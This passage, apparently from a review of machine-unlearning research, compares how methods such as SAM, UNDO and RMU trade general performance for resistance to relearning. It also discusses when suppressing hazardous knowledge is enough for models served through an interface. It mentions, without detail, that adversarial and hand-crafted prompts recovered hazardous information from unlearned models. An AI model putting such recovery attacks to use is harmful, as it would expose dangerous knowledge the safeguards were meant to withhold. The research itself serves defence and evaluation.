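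Increasing the strength of a single method gives clearer evidence of a trade-off. When Fan and colleagues raised SAM's ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 in a test on the Harry Potter novels, the score on material to keep fell from 35.5 to 23.9, with little gain in resistance to relearning. After relearning, word-for-word recall of the novels was 53.0 instead of 58.4, but the score on questions about them was slightly higher.

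The decline is steeper with UNDO. Gemma's MMLU score after repair was 49% with α = 0.25, 37% with α = 0.35, and 25%, the level of random guessing, with α = 0.6. But much of this loss may be due to too little repair. Lee and colleagues distilled on 300 million tokens, about 0.015% of the two trillion used in Gemma's original training. With α = 0.6, their small models needed 20% to 35% of their training text for repair, and the same share for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. A company with enough computing power might therefore get much of the resistance to relearning without such losses.

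Tran and Woo also prove an upper limit on how much their method can increase the loss on retained data. Stronger noise and gradient ascent raise that limit, which allows more damage but doesn't show that it must occur. In their image generators, the quality of unrelated images improved.

CRISP's biology test leaves out virology, where RMU did the most harm, and the MMLU averages could hide a loss there. Stronger resistance to relearning can clearly reduce general performance, but these experiments don't establish how much more knowledge close to the target it destroys.

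### When suppression may be enough

A developer may not need to remove the knowledge. One of the WMDP benchmark's authors responded to criticism of RMU by saying it was meant for models served through an interface, where users cannot alter the final weights. Deeb and Roger grant that making dangerous information hard enough to access may be enough for safety. When users can reach a model only through an interface, recovery after fine-tuning is weak evidence of what an ordinary user could get, and resistance to cleverly written prompts matters more.

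SAM did well by that standard. Adversarial prompts brought back much of the hazardous knowledge that NPO alone had suppressed, but they had no measurable effect on the model unlearned with NPO and SAM. So although SAM's flattening only delayed relearning, it may still be valuable to a company that controls the weights.

Nobody can try every prompt, so it is difficult to know when the knowledge is hard enough to access. Deeb and Roger cite hand-crafted attacks that recovered hazardous information from a model unlearned with RMU, even though many automated attacks had failed.
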